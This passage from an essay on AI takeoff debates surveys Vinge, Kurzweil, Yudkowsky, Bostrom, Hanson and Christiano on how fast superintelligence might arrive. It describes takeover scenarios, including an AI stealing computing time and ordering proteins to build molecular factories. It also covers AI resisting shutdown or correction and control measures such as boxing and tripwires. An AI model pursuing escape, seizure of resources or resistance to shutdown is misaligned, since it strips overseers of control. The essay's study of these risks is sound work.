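Drexler had a chance to reply five years later and did not, though in 2019 he proposed relying on many specialised AI services instead of a single confined mind.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the hope of taking part

Vinge's jailers and prisoner are separate beings with separate interests, but Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the separation between humans and machines to break down. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec treated intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and described how a person might move their mind into a computer bit by bit. Vinge later called one of Moravec's scenarios a soft takeoff, meaning a slow transition. In Vinge's summary, ordinary humans keep the Earth while "hardball competition" goes on everywhere else, though it is not obvious why the competitors would leave the Earth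 alone.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended exponential trends in computing and put the singularity in 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines, so the rapidly growing intelligence would still be partly theirs. The blogger Miessler writes in *What the Singularity Actually Means* that most people learned the word from this book. That is only an impression, but the dictionary also quotes a 2011 *New Yorker* article that credits the term to Kurzweil instead of Vinge. The word's meaning changed a little as it spread. Vinge had meant a point at which prediction fails, but Kurzweil predicted a good deal about what would follow.

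If people and machines merged, there would be no separate machine to control. In 1993 Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be safer, but after going through the possible projects he was no longer sure. Enhancing a few individuals might create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of deadly competition had also shaped human nature, and a mind designed from scratch might be kinder. He also wondered how much sympathy a mind that had grown for thousands of years would have for the person it once was.

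Speed is also a problem for merging. If the computer half of a merged mind doubles in power every year or two and the brain does not, the brain will soon do only a very small share of the thinking. People would then have to trust the machine half much as they would have to trust a separate machine. Merging helps most if the change is slow, which is what Moravec and Kurzweil expected.

### The 1998 comments: can growth run away?

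The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, reports that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, himself included. Good, Moravec and Drexler were invited but did not take part. Vinge answered each comment, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list.

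The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford commented briefly that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. The physicist Michael Nielsen quoted the passage for discussion in *Singularity* (1998). As an illustration, suppose that intelligence x grows at a rate equal to its square, so that dx/dt = x². It then becomes infinite after a finite time. If resistance subtracts a term cx³ from the growth rate, x levels off at 1/c instead.

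Benford was surely right that some such resistance always exists, such as breakdowns, power failures and the anger of people left behind. But this alone implies little about how far intelligence could rise. In the equation, if x starts at 1 and c is one millionth, intelligence still rises a millionfold, and for most of the rise the curve looks almost the same as the one that goes to infinity. Vinge replied that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He also doubted that superhuman beings would depend on everyone else for long, since they would soon have their own infrastructure.

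Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the singularity, had offered a simple model of the runaway. In it, computers as intelligent as people take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after six months. The times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in power. He also doubted that hiring twice as many hardware researchers would halve that time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the model only as an illustration of positive feedback, not a realistic forecast.

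Hanson explained in his own comment why the feedback might weaken. If an engineer could always make itself 1% smarter with the same amount of effort, its intelligence would explode. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen steadily for decades without accelerating, and computers had made chip designers far more productive without making chips improve any faster, because the chips had become harder to design. He argued that a faster mind, like a fall in the cost of one kind of production, would make the economy jump once but not necessarily grow faster afterwards.

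His examples are good reason not to assume that smarter designers mean faster progress. They are less decisive about Vinge's case, because people were still doing most of the thinking in all of them. The programmer Hal Finney made this point in the discussion, and suggested that computers might have been too small a part of the world's brainpower for their effect to show. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its existing rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be far faster than any growth in history, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

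The philosopher Max More questioned whether human-level machines would quickly lead to superhuman ones. He observed that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not used it to make anyone smarter. Even very fast machines, he argued, would have to wait for experiments and work with slower organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with large improvements that might take decades or centuries.

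Vinge did not really rebut these arguments. He still thought the transition would be "superfast", mostly by analogy with past progress, but he said that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it. He also described how he might be wrong. Software's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold increase in power brings the same small improvement. Large projects would then keep failing because they were too complex.

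Vinge suggested a way to tell whether stagnation or a singularity was coming. He would bet on stagnation if programmers went on writing exact instructions, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology and the most powerful systems became easiest to describe as if they were animals. He thought this might be visible in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of programming line by line, fit the second description well and began to dominate AI in the early 2010s. Vinge's prediction about method was good, but it doesn't establish how fast such systems can improve themselves.

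### Can one group win the race?

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, thought it unlikely that the first group with superintelligence would gain unlimited power over everyone else. He argued that America had nuclear weapons first and still could not stop other countries from developing them. He also expected superintelligence to emerge among competing groups, after much earlier research and many prototypes. To dominate, the first group would have to detect every rival project and be far enough ahead to stop them all from succeeding.

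The nuclear comparison is useful but imperfect, because a bomb does little to help its owner design the next one. In reply, Vinge imagined two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence will win for good. As their programs accelerate, the race comes down to its final hours, and each side takes enormous risks. He thought this could cause human extinction. The danger comes from both sides' belief that the winner's victory will be permanent, so it exists even if nobody gains control of the world.

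### Bostrom's three claims

Nick Bostrom complained that writers used "the singularity" for at least three different things: verticality (extremely rapid progress), superintelligence and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. He asked whether it would still be a singularity if progress became vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could foresee the results. Vinge answered that superintelligence was the core of his idea and that vertical progress was a plausible side effect.

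Vinge's claim that the world after the singularity would be "unknowable" caused the most disagreement, and several commentators objected to it. Hanson replied that people can understand many kinds of minds, including some much more capable than their own, at least in outline. Vinge retreated to the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which Hanson (1998) mostly accepted in *Singularity*.

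Bostrom saw a practical danger in the stronger claim. If people can't know anything about the world after superintelligence, they have no reason to try to make it go well, because they can't foresee the effects of anything they do now. The control problem makes sense only if people can predict something about what a superintelligent machine would do.

He thought they could, because the outcome would depend on the machine's values, which would come from its makers. The machine would have great power to shape the world to those values, and intelligence alone would not make it rebel in favour of some nobler purpose. At the time, Yudkowsky believed nearly the opposite. He thought superintelligent machines would be better than people at working out the ultimate good, and that giving an AI arbitrary goals was "a hideously bad idea". He saw trying to control the machine as the main danger.

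Bostrom's view was closer to the later arguments about control, but it was also calmer. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, "except that it is hard to imagine why somebody would choose" to build one. He allowed that a machine might acquire values its makers never intended, but only if they made a serious mistake. Wiener had already described how easily such a mistake could happen, using the example of a machine that pursued victory under rules that did not match what its owners wanted. A machine can end up with an equally pointless goal without anyone choosing it, and Bostrom later treated such mistakes as a central danger.

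## Fast takeoff by a single system: Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky at first warned against attempts to control a superintelligent machine. He then founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first meant to build safe advanced AI itself, as Burden et al. recount. Three years after his warning, he published a book-length plan for giving a superintelligent machine good goals. Bostrom reached a similar position at Oxford. Both argued that a single machine might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone else could catch up, and that the future would then depend on that machine's goals. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the fullest academic version of this argument.

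### The seed AI

Yudkowsky's default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was a single "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself. Each new version should be better at making improvements as well as at other tasks. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) draws the same distinction between weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method, and strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. A chess program that learns by playing against itself shows only weak self-improvement, because it gets better at chess but not at writing chess programs.

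In 2001, Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that a self-modifying program could begin open-ended self-improvement before it had general intelligence, and that it might reach superintelligence in "weeks or hours". Critics often picture the seed AI as already slightly more intelligent than a person. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes an essay in which the AI researcher François Chollet describes the premise this way.

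Part of this was engineering caution. Yudkowsky wrote that someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, goals that stay good through an overnight takeoff will probably survive a slow one, but goals tested only in a slow takeoff may not survive a fast one. This is a sensible approach to design, but it is not evidence about what will happen. Yudkowsky distinguished this caution from prediction, and said he also thought an "ultrarapid takeoff" was the most likely scenario. He based that claim on the dynamics of self-improvement, which he tried to analyse only later.

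Yudkowsky thought that a single AI would be easier to make safe than many AIs with different goals, so he did not treat the single machine as a cautious assumption. Among millions of systems, one bad one could do severe damage, but with only one machine, a good design could succeed completely. He imagined a superintelligence that acted as a kind of operating system for all the matter within human reach, preventing people from harming one another against their will and otherwise leaving them free. He argued that it need not abuse this power, because humans evolved the tendency to abuse power and a machine might lack it.

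All of this depends on the machine having the right goals, a requirement Yudkowsky summed up as "Get it right the first time". He meant that the first version to surpass human intelligence must contain no irrecoverable mistakes, though he thought it nearly certain that programmers would make mistakes of some kind. So he wanted a machine that would want to find and correct errors in its own goals. If the programmers forgot to mention animals, for example, the machine should work out what they would have said instead of exploiting the omission. The plan reduces the number of things people have to get right in advance, but not to zero, because a machine with a fault in the part that corrects faults may have no reason to repair it.

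### The atomic pile

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He repeated the comparison, with more of the physics, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for MIRI.

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Such a reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Fermi had calculated that k would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so the team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and then drew one out in stages. After each earlier stage,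 the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

One more layer of the same bricks had raised k from just below one to just above it, without changing the process inside the pile. The analogous number for AI is how many further improvements each improvement leads to. At 0.99, a single improvement leads to about 100 in all before the process stops, while at 1.01 the process continues for as long as the number stays there. So a researcher who watched only the output could see years of modest gains and have no warning of what the next small change would do.

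The comparison is less helpful for judging whether k would stay above one. Research problems, unlike uranium bricks, differ in difficulty, and people usually solve the easier ones first. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he intended the chain reaction as a simple process to think about before a complicated one, not as an argument by analogy.

The pile also shows that speed depends on the time between neutron generations as well as on k. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when fission products break down, and Fermi's pile had a k above 1 only because of them. At k = 1.0006, the total number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. The late neutrons stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second, so each doubling took about two minutes. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had reached the same k, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second, and nobody could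 have pushed the rod back in time.

Ord makes the corresponding point about AI. He argues that the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, is crucial to how an intelligence explosion behaves, and that progress cannot head towards infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose ability doubles with each trip around the loop, so that ten trips multiply it by about a thousand. Those ten trips take ten days if each means rewriting some code and testing it overnight, two and a half years if each means training a new model for three months, and thirty years if each means spending three years building a chip factory.

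Yudkowsky's fast takeoff requires a feedback loop with short cycles, and he described one in 2013. In his scenario, the AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on other people's computers. Neither step requires a new factory. By the time these gains run out, the AI is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promise results within 72 hours, and uses the proteins they make to build molecular factories, which build much faster computers.

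One step in this story was predicting the structure of proteins, which Yudkowsky used as an example of a problem a self-improving mind might solve. People have since solved it with DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that has no goals of its own and predicts the structure of most proteins well. This did not lead straight to molecular factories, because predicting a protein's shape is only a small part of designing a machine out of proteins. Laboratory experiments also take time, and a faster mind can reduce the number of experiments more easily than the length of each one.

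Yudkowsky thought AI would be worse than the pile in two respects. First, Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate the danger point in advance, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. A 2006 draft of the earlier chapter opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Second, an AI might resist attempts to control it if they would frustrate one of its goals, whereas uranium bricks do not resist the insertion of a control rod. The first difference applies to any AI, but the second applies only to an agent.

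### Einstein and the village idiot

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also argued that people misjudge how much progress remains once a machine reaches human level. They tend to put the "village idiot" near the bottom of the scale of intelligence and Einstein near the top. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and all the minds someone could build, the two would be almost at the same point, because they belong to one species and have very similar brains.

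If this is right, an AI that climbs the scale at a steady pace will seem unimpressive for a long time, even after it passes the mouse and the chimpanzee. Then it will reach the least intelligent human and overtake Einstein soon afterwards. Observers will think they have seen a sudden jump, although the pace never changed. Bostrom makes the same point in *Superintelligence*, and it is probably the best reason to expect a short takeoff even without self-improvement.

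But the similarity of human brains is only indirect evidence that the distance is short for an engineer. Chess programs could beat ordinary club players by the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about thirty years to cross a range that is tiny in Yudkowsky's picture. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in only five months. The time varies a good deal from one skill to another. AI also improves unevenly. A system may be far beyond Einstein in one subject while making mistakes in another that no village idiot would make, so there may be no short period in which it passes people in everything.

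### What human evolution suggests

A common reason to expect self-improvement to stall is that each further gain may take exponentially more effort than the last. Yudkowsky, who argues against this view, gives a simple version of it. Suppose that w units of effort produce an improvement of only log(w). If the AI adds this improvement to its original effort, the next result is log(w + log(w)), which is barely more than log(w). With 1,000 units and natural logarithms, the first result is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. In such a world, a million artificial von Neumanns would not achieve much more than one, and might not be worth the expense of building.

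Yudkowsky's main evidence against this is human evolution. If better brains had become exponentially harder to produce, each step towards modern humans should have taken far longer than the one before. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On the usual dates, each step took very roughly two million years. The later steps were also at least as valuable, since they led to a species that could do science.

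He adds that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in better tools and institutions, but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their brains' low-level algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. So even if human progress has been merely exponential, Yudkowsky thinks an AI's growth should be much steeper.

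He admits that the evolutionary argument is "incredibly oversimplified" in this form. Years are a poor measure of effort, because selection for intelligence may have been stronger in the later period. Yudkowsky also discusses a selection effect. Only a species that became intelligent can ask how hard that was, so its ancestors may have been unusually lucky. And much of what separates people from chimpanzees may come from language and culture, which let each generation keep what earlier ones learned. Robin Hanson gave culture more of the credit when he and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog. MIRI later collected the exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If Hanson is right, AI may already have had much of the benefit of culture, because developers train it on what people have written.

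The evidence from evolution still seems to count against the pessimistic formula. It suggests that a blind process could improve brains of roughly human design without further improvements rapidly becoming harder. It is weaker evidence about whether k for an AI would be 1.01 or 2, or how long each cycle of self-improvement would take. A prediction of weeks or hours needs both numbers.

### Bostrom's equation

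Bostrom replaced the multiplication factor with a more general formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether from its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort each additional unit of intelligence requires. Progress can therefore speed up because more effort goes in or because improvement gets easier.

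The important moment is what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Before it, optimization power depends mostly on people and grows fairly slowly. After it, optimization power grows with the intelligence of the system. Call that intelligence I. What happens next depends on how recalcitrance changes:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially.
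- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and I grows in a straight line.
- If recalcitrance rises with the square of I, growth gets slower and slower.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion as I rises, the rate of growth depends on the square of I. This is the runaway equation that Nielsen used in 1998.

Even exponential growth can be slow. If recalcitrance is constant but high, intelligence might double only once every ten years after the crossover. Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff therefore required recalcitrance to be low as well as fairly steady, and he thought it probably would be for software.

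He gave several reasons. People can copy and edit a program at once, whereas improving a human brain means waiting for a child to grow up or operating on an adult. A program that works can also run on more computers. If software were the last obstacle to human-level AI, the world might already have enough hardware to run many copies or to run one copy very fast, which Bostrom called a hardware overhang. A system that could understand what it read could quickly absorb a large library. And if a single missing idea was holding the system back, finding it might raise the system from well below human level to well above it.

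Since then, developers have used up some of these reserves before reaching superintelligence. Language models are trained on a large share of all public text, in some of the largest data centres ever built. This leaves less unused hardware and unread text for a new system to exploit than Bostrom had reason to expect in 2014. His point about algorithms has held up better. Yudkowsky reports that chess programs had recently improved much faster through better algorithms than through better hardware. He also reports that exponentially more computing power brought only a steady rise in a fixed program's playing strength, so chess is evidence of low recalcitrance for algorithms and high recalcitrance for hardware.

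The equation is close to a definition and predicts very little by itself. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can measure recalcitrance directly, and a suitable choice of numbers will fit almost any history. The equation does make disagreements clearer, because someone who expects a slow takeoff has to say either that little effort will go into improving AI, which is hard to believe, or that improvement will be difficult from the start or soon become difficult.

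Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* describes as close to common usage. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments could pass laws, see how they worked and change them. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could respond but would have to improvise. A fast one lasts minutes to days, so people would hardly have time to think, and everything would depend on preparations they had already made. Bostrom thought a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive, though he did not rule out a slow one.

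### From a fast takeoff to one set of goals

Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff could let one machine's goals determine the future combines several claims that do not all depend on the same conditions.

| Link in the argument | Does it need speed? | Does it need a single leader? | Does it need an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project gets far ahead | Yes, compared with how far behind its rivals are | No, it produces one | No |
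| The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage | Mainly to stop rivals catching up | Yes | No, people could use a tool |
| The system's own goals decide the outcome | No | One set of goals, but not one machine | Yes |
| Nobody can correct a mistake afterwards | Not if the system can resist correction | No | Yes, unless the harm is done before anyone notices |

Whether one project gets far ahead depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between competitors. For the atomic bomb, the gap between the first American and Soviet tests was about four years. If the second AI project is six months behind the first, a takeoff of three days will be over before the second project's begins. In a takeoff of thirty years, the same six months will hardly matter, and new competitors will have time to enter. A takeoff of about a year could produce either a single leader or several close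 competitors. So a single leader is a reasonable prediction for Bostrom's fast takeoff, but much less certain for a moderate one.

The leader must also stay ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread belief that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. This is true only if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose that two projects both double their systems' ability every month and one is two months ahead. The leader will stay four times as capable and two months ahead. If doublings speed up until each takes a week, a two-month lead amounts to more than eight doublings, and the leader will be over 250 times as capable. Even then, the lead could disappear suddenly if the follower stole the leader's software or copied its methods.

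A lead in intelligence becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if it produces power over the physical world. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be good at strategy, persuasion, hacking, making money and inventing technology, and a system with no body could use these skills to get people to act for it. Amadori and colleagues list more conventional routes, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, drone swarms and missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. Most of these require factories and field tests, so a takeoff that lasted three days in software might still take months or years to produce a military advantage. Rivals could use that time if they knew what was happening.

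A project with such an advantage might not use it. Sandberg pointed out in 1998 that the United States did not try to take over the world while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom answered that people in that position hold back because they are unsure of success, disagree with one another, fear the consequences and have no single aim that overrides the others. An AI that pursued a single open-ended goal might have none of these reasons for restraint. This is a good answer if the leader is such an AI, but the American example remains relevant if the leader is a government with a very powerful tool.

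If the leading system is a tool, or an agent that does what its owners want, the outcome depends on the owners. They might set up a dictatorship, but people would not have lost control to a machine. Amadori and colleagues distinguish those who think the first country with superintelligence will dominate the rest from those who think superintelligence will escape everyone's control and probably cause human extinction. Both groups expect very rapid progress, but they disagree about whether the winner of the race will be able to control what it has built.

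Several machines can share one set of goals. Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, describes a group of AIs that one developer built to pursue shared goals. None of them would need to be superintelligent alone, because they might coordinate far better than any group of people. It would be hard to say whether they were many AIs or one AI with many parts. This possibility makes the third link easier to satisfy, since companies already run many copies of the same model. But copies share goals only if their training gave them goals that refer to the same things. For example, two copies could be rivals if each had the goal of completing its own task.

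### Why the first attempt would have to succeed

If every step of the argument holds, engineers can't rely on their usual method of building something, watching it fail and building a better one. They could do this only with systems too weak to take over. Once a system had a decisive strategic advantage, people could change its goals only if it let them. A fast takeoff would also leave no time to learn from the intermediate stages.

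Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can test the parts on Earth, but they can only approximate the conditions the craft will meet, and NASA's Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something its engineers did not anticipate. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* calls the decisive attempt the "first critical try". He thinks human science could probably solve the problem with a century of work and unlimited attempts. A comment on the post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Christiano's objection that people can still learn a great deal from experiments before that try.

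Solving the problem in advance may also mean choosing a different design from the start. One speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) guessed that the quickest route to human-level AI would be "some massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised algorithms, and that someone who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different. The first guess was a good forecast of how the field developed. If the second is also right, the developers who move fastest will tend to have the systems that are hardest to make safe.

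Bostrom divided possible solutions into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

Capability control includes keeping the system on an isolated computer with a narrow channel to the outside, as Drexler had proposed. Developers could also withhold information or computing power to keep the system too weak to be dangerous. They could install tripwires, automatic checks that shut the system down if it shows signs of forbidden activity, or arrange rewards that the system would lose if it misbehaved.

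Developers can use these methods without knowing the system's goals. But the limits make the system less useful, so its owners will want to relax them, and Vinge's argument about less careful competitors applies too. In 2001 Yudkowsky ruled out any plan that relied on a system's limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected such a plan to work for a while and then fail completely. Bostrom was a little more favorable to capability control, and treated it as a temporary and supplementary measure. Temporary control could be very valuable if it gave developers six months to examine a system before they trusted it.

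Motivation selection is meant to ensure that the system would not misuse its abilities. The obvious method is to write down rules or a goal. Another is to give the system modest ambitions, such as answering questions while affecting the world as little as possible. A third is to start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, perhaps a human one, and make it more intelligent. Finally, developers could tell the system how to work out its values instead of specifying them.

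Writing the goal down is hard. In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine turns the Earth into paperclips. Burden et al. explain why he thought that asking for only a million paperclips would not fix this. The machine could never be certain that it had made exactly a million, so it might turn the planet into equipment for counting them again. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system does what someone asked in a way that nobody wanted.

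The counting machine is frightening because it maximises its probability of success, so it would use up a planet to reduce even a one-in-a-billion doubt. A machine that only needed to be 99.9% sure would finish the job and stop. Burden et al. point out that people do not behave like maximisers, and that it is unclear whether advanced AI would. The example is therefore a strong warning about maximisers, but not about every system that has a goal.

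Yudkowsky also objected to simple goals more generally. He argued that human values are highly detailed, and that happiness, freedom, justice and the rest cannot all be reduced to one principle. A machine with the goal "make humans happy" might drug everyone. He therefore favoured the indirect approach. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and that it should act where these wishes agreed. Burden et al. object that he never settled how much agreement would be enough. Developers would also still face much of the original difficulty, because they would have to give the AI the goal of carrying out this procedure and not a slightly different one.

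Limits on a system can depend on its goals. An off switch, for example, works reliably only if the system is willing to let people use it. Soares and colleagues, whose work Burden et al. summarise, considered an AI that assigns a value to being switched off. If the value is too low, the AI will resist, and if it is too high, the AI will try to provoke people into pressing the switch. An AI that is exactly indifferent may take large risks, since it loses nothing by being switched off.

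### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case for general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They still expect superintelligence to cause human extinction, but they have dropped two claims that once seemed central.

One is fast self-improvement. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say it is "decently likely" that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed, but that their argument doesn't require it. AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, and it doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly.

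The other is the single leader, an AI called Sable that is far ahead of all the others in the book's story. In the supplement, under *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, the authors say this is partly their best guess and partly easier to write. They note that AlphaGo and ChatGPT each had almost no rivals at first. They accept that other companies later caught up with ChatGPT, which is a reason to doubt that a first success brings a lasting lead. But they think a group of AIs could also take power at humanity's expense, so the number of leaders makes little difference to their conclusion.

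Speed still matters to them as a reason to act soon. They repeat the nuclear comparison and also point out that a human brain is similar to a chimpanzee's but three or four times larger. They argue that a modest increase in the same basic material let humans cross some threshold that chimpanzees did not, and that AI might cross one too, though they do not know where it is. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they conclude that people cannot safely wait for clearer evidence, because AI research might quietly get out of control inside a laboratory.

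Their own figures weaken the comparison with brains. They note that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and that one unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a thousandfold increase in four years, or about five fourfold increases in a row. The models became much more capable in several stages, but no stage put one model as far ahead of the rest as humans are ahead of chimpanzees. The authors suggest that long-term memory or continuous learning could be the missing piece, and past increases in size do not rule out a threshold that may still lie ahead.

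The argument is harder to refute without the assumptions of a fast takeoff and a single leading system, since evidence of gradual progress among many companies no longer counts directly against it. It also depends more on its remaining premises. Yudkowsky and Soares now rely heavily on the claim that developers train a modern AI and hope that suitable goals result, rather than writing its goals themselves. The argument also requires that the final system be an agent that acts on the wrong goals, and that people fail to notice and correct those goals while they still can. In 2001 Yudkowsky concluded that designers had to solve the problem before they started a seed AI. By 2025 he and Soares wanted governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

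They are probably too quick to say that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome. If the problem is solvable with enough time and enough attempts, as *AGI Ruin* says, then a slower takeoff should improve the odds. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* guessed that three years with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. That is only one reader's impression, but the direction seems right. Yudkowsky would answer that even a slow takeoff includes a first moment at which AI could overpower people, and that nobody can rehearse it. The extra years help only if what people learn from weaker systems still holds for the first system that could overpower them.

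## Gradual takeoff across the economy: Hanson, Christiano and Davidson

Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson agree with Yudkowsky and Bostrom that AI could eventually change the world very quickly, but disagree with them about what happens just before that. Hanson, Christiano and Davidson expect many organisations to build and sell many useful systems, each somewhat better than the last, so that AI is already changing the economy greatly before anybody builds a superintelligence. If they are right, one project is unlikely to overtake the world in secret, and people will have some experience of powerful AI before they face the most dangerous kind.

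### Hanson on trade and small innovations

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". MIRI records that James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts, and that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have enormous effects and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely a single hand-written program was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

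Hanson's main reason was that useful knowledge mostly accumulates through a great many small improvements by many people in many places. Better gears helped engineers build steam engines, and steam engines made railways possible, but no single person invented industry. Inventors also trade, because buying a good part is usually cheaper than reinventing it. A firm that refused to trade would have to match everyone else's progress by itself. An AI project that discovered a better learning method would still need other people's chips, data and tools, and it would probably earn more by selling its results than by hiding them. Its suppliers, customers and imitators would then advance too.

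He illustrated this with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose managers claim that its tools are so good at improving one another that the company will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. An investor should ask why these tools need so little from outside. Hanson also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and some of the first hypertext, but other people took up its ideas, and it never pulled ahead of the rest of the computer industry.

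This is a good argument about human firms, which all have to hire from the same limited supply of people. It is weaker for an AI that could do every part of its own improvement, because its owners could copy it instead of hiring. Such an AI might still depend on outsiders for hardware, and Hanson's argument is probably strongest there. AI companies buy most of their chips from a few manufacturers, and no AI company could quickly replace the whole supply chain.

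Hanson expected growth to be fast. In 2008 he described human history as a few long periods of fairly steady growth, separated by short transitions to a much faster rate. By his estimates, the economy of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years, farming economies about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Growth sped up roughly 250 times with farming and 60 times with industry. Another jump in that range would reduce the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own estimate was shorter, between a week and a month.

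An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the figures for prehistoric output are rough guesses, so the estimate deserves little confidence. But someone can reject Yudkowsky's scenario and still expect explosive growth, as Hanson does. In his scenario the whole economy grows at this rate, and anyone who owns part of it gains.

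This picture of shared growth is plausible only if goods and ideas also spread much faster than they do now. If everyone's output doubles monthly, a country that joins three months late will have one-eighth the output of a leader that started out equal. Even widely shared growth can give those who start first a great deal of power. Britain industrialised first and went on to rule about a quarter of the world's land, although other countries eventually caught up.

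Hanson expected the transition to come from brain emulations, which are working software copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster, which makes Hanson's scenario less relevant than it was in 2008. His argument about trade doesn't depend on emulations, though. The present industry is far more concentrated than Hanson's economy of traders, but it doesn't have the single leader that the other side pictured. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which argues that AI helps to improve itself but that this won't cause a fast takeoff, describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating as an oligopoly.

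### Christiano on the machine that comes before

Christiano gave the gradual view its best-known modern form in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that someone will have a merely very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. The weaker system might make world output grow by 50% a year rather than 100%. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years, not months or decades.

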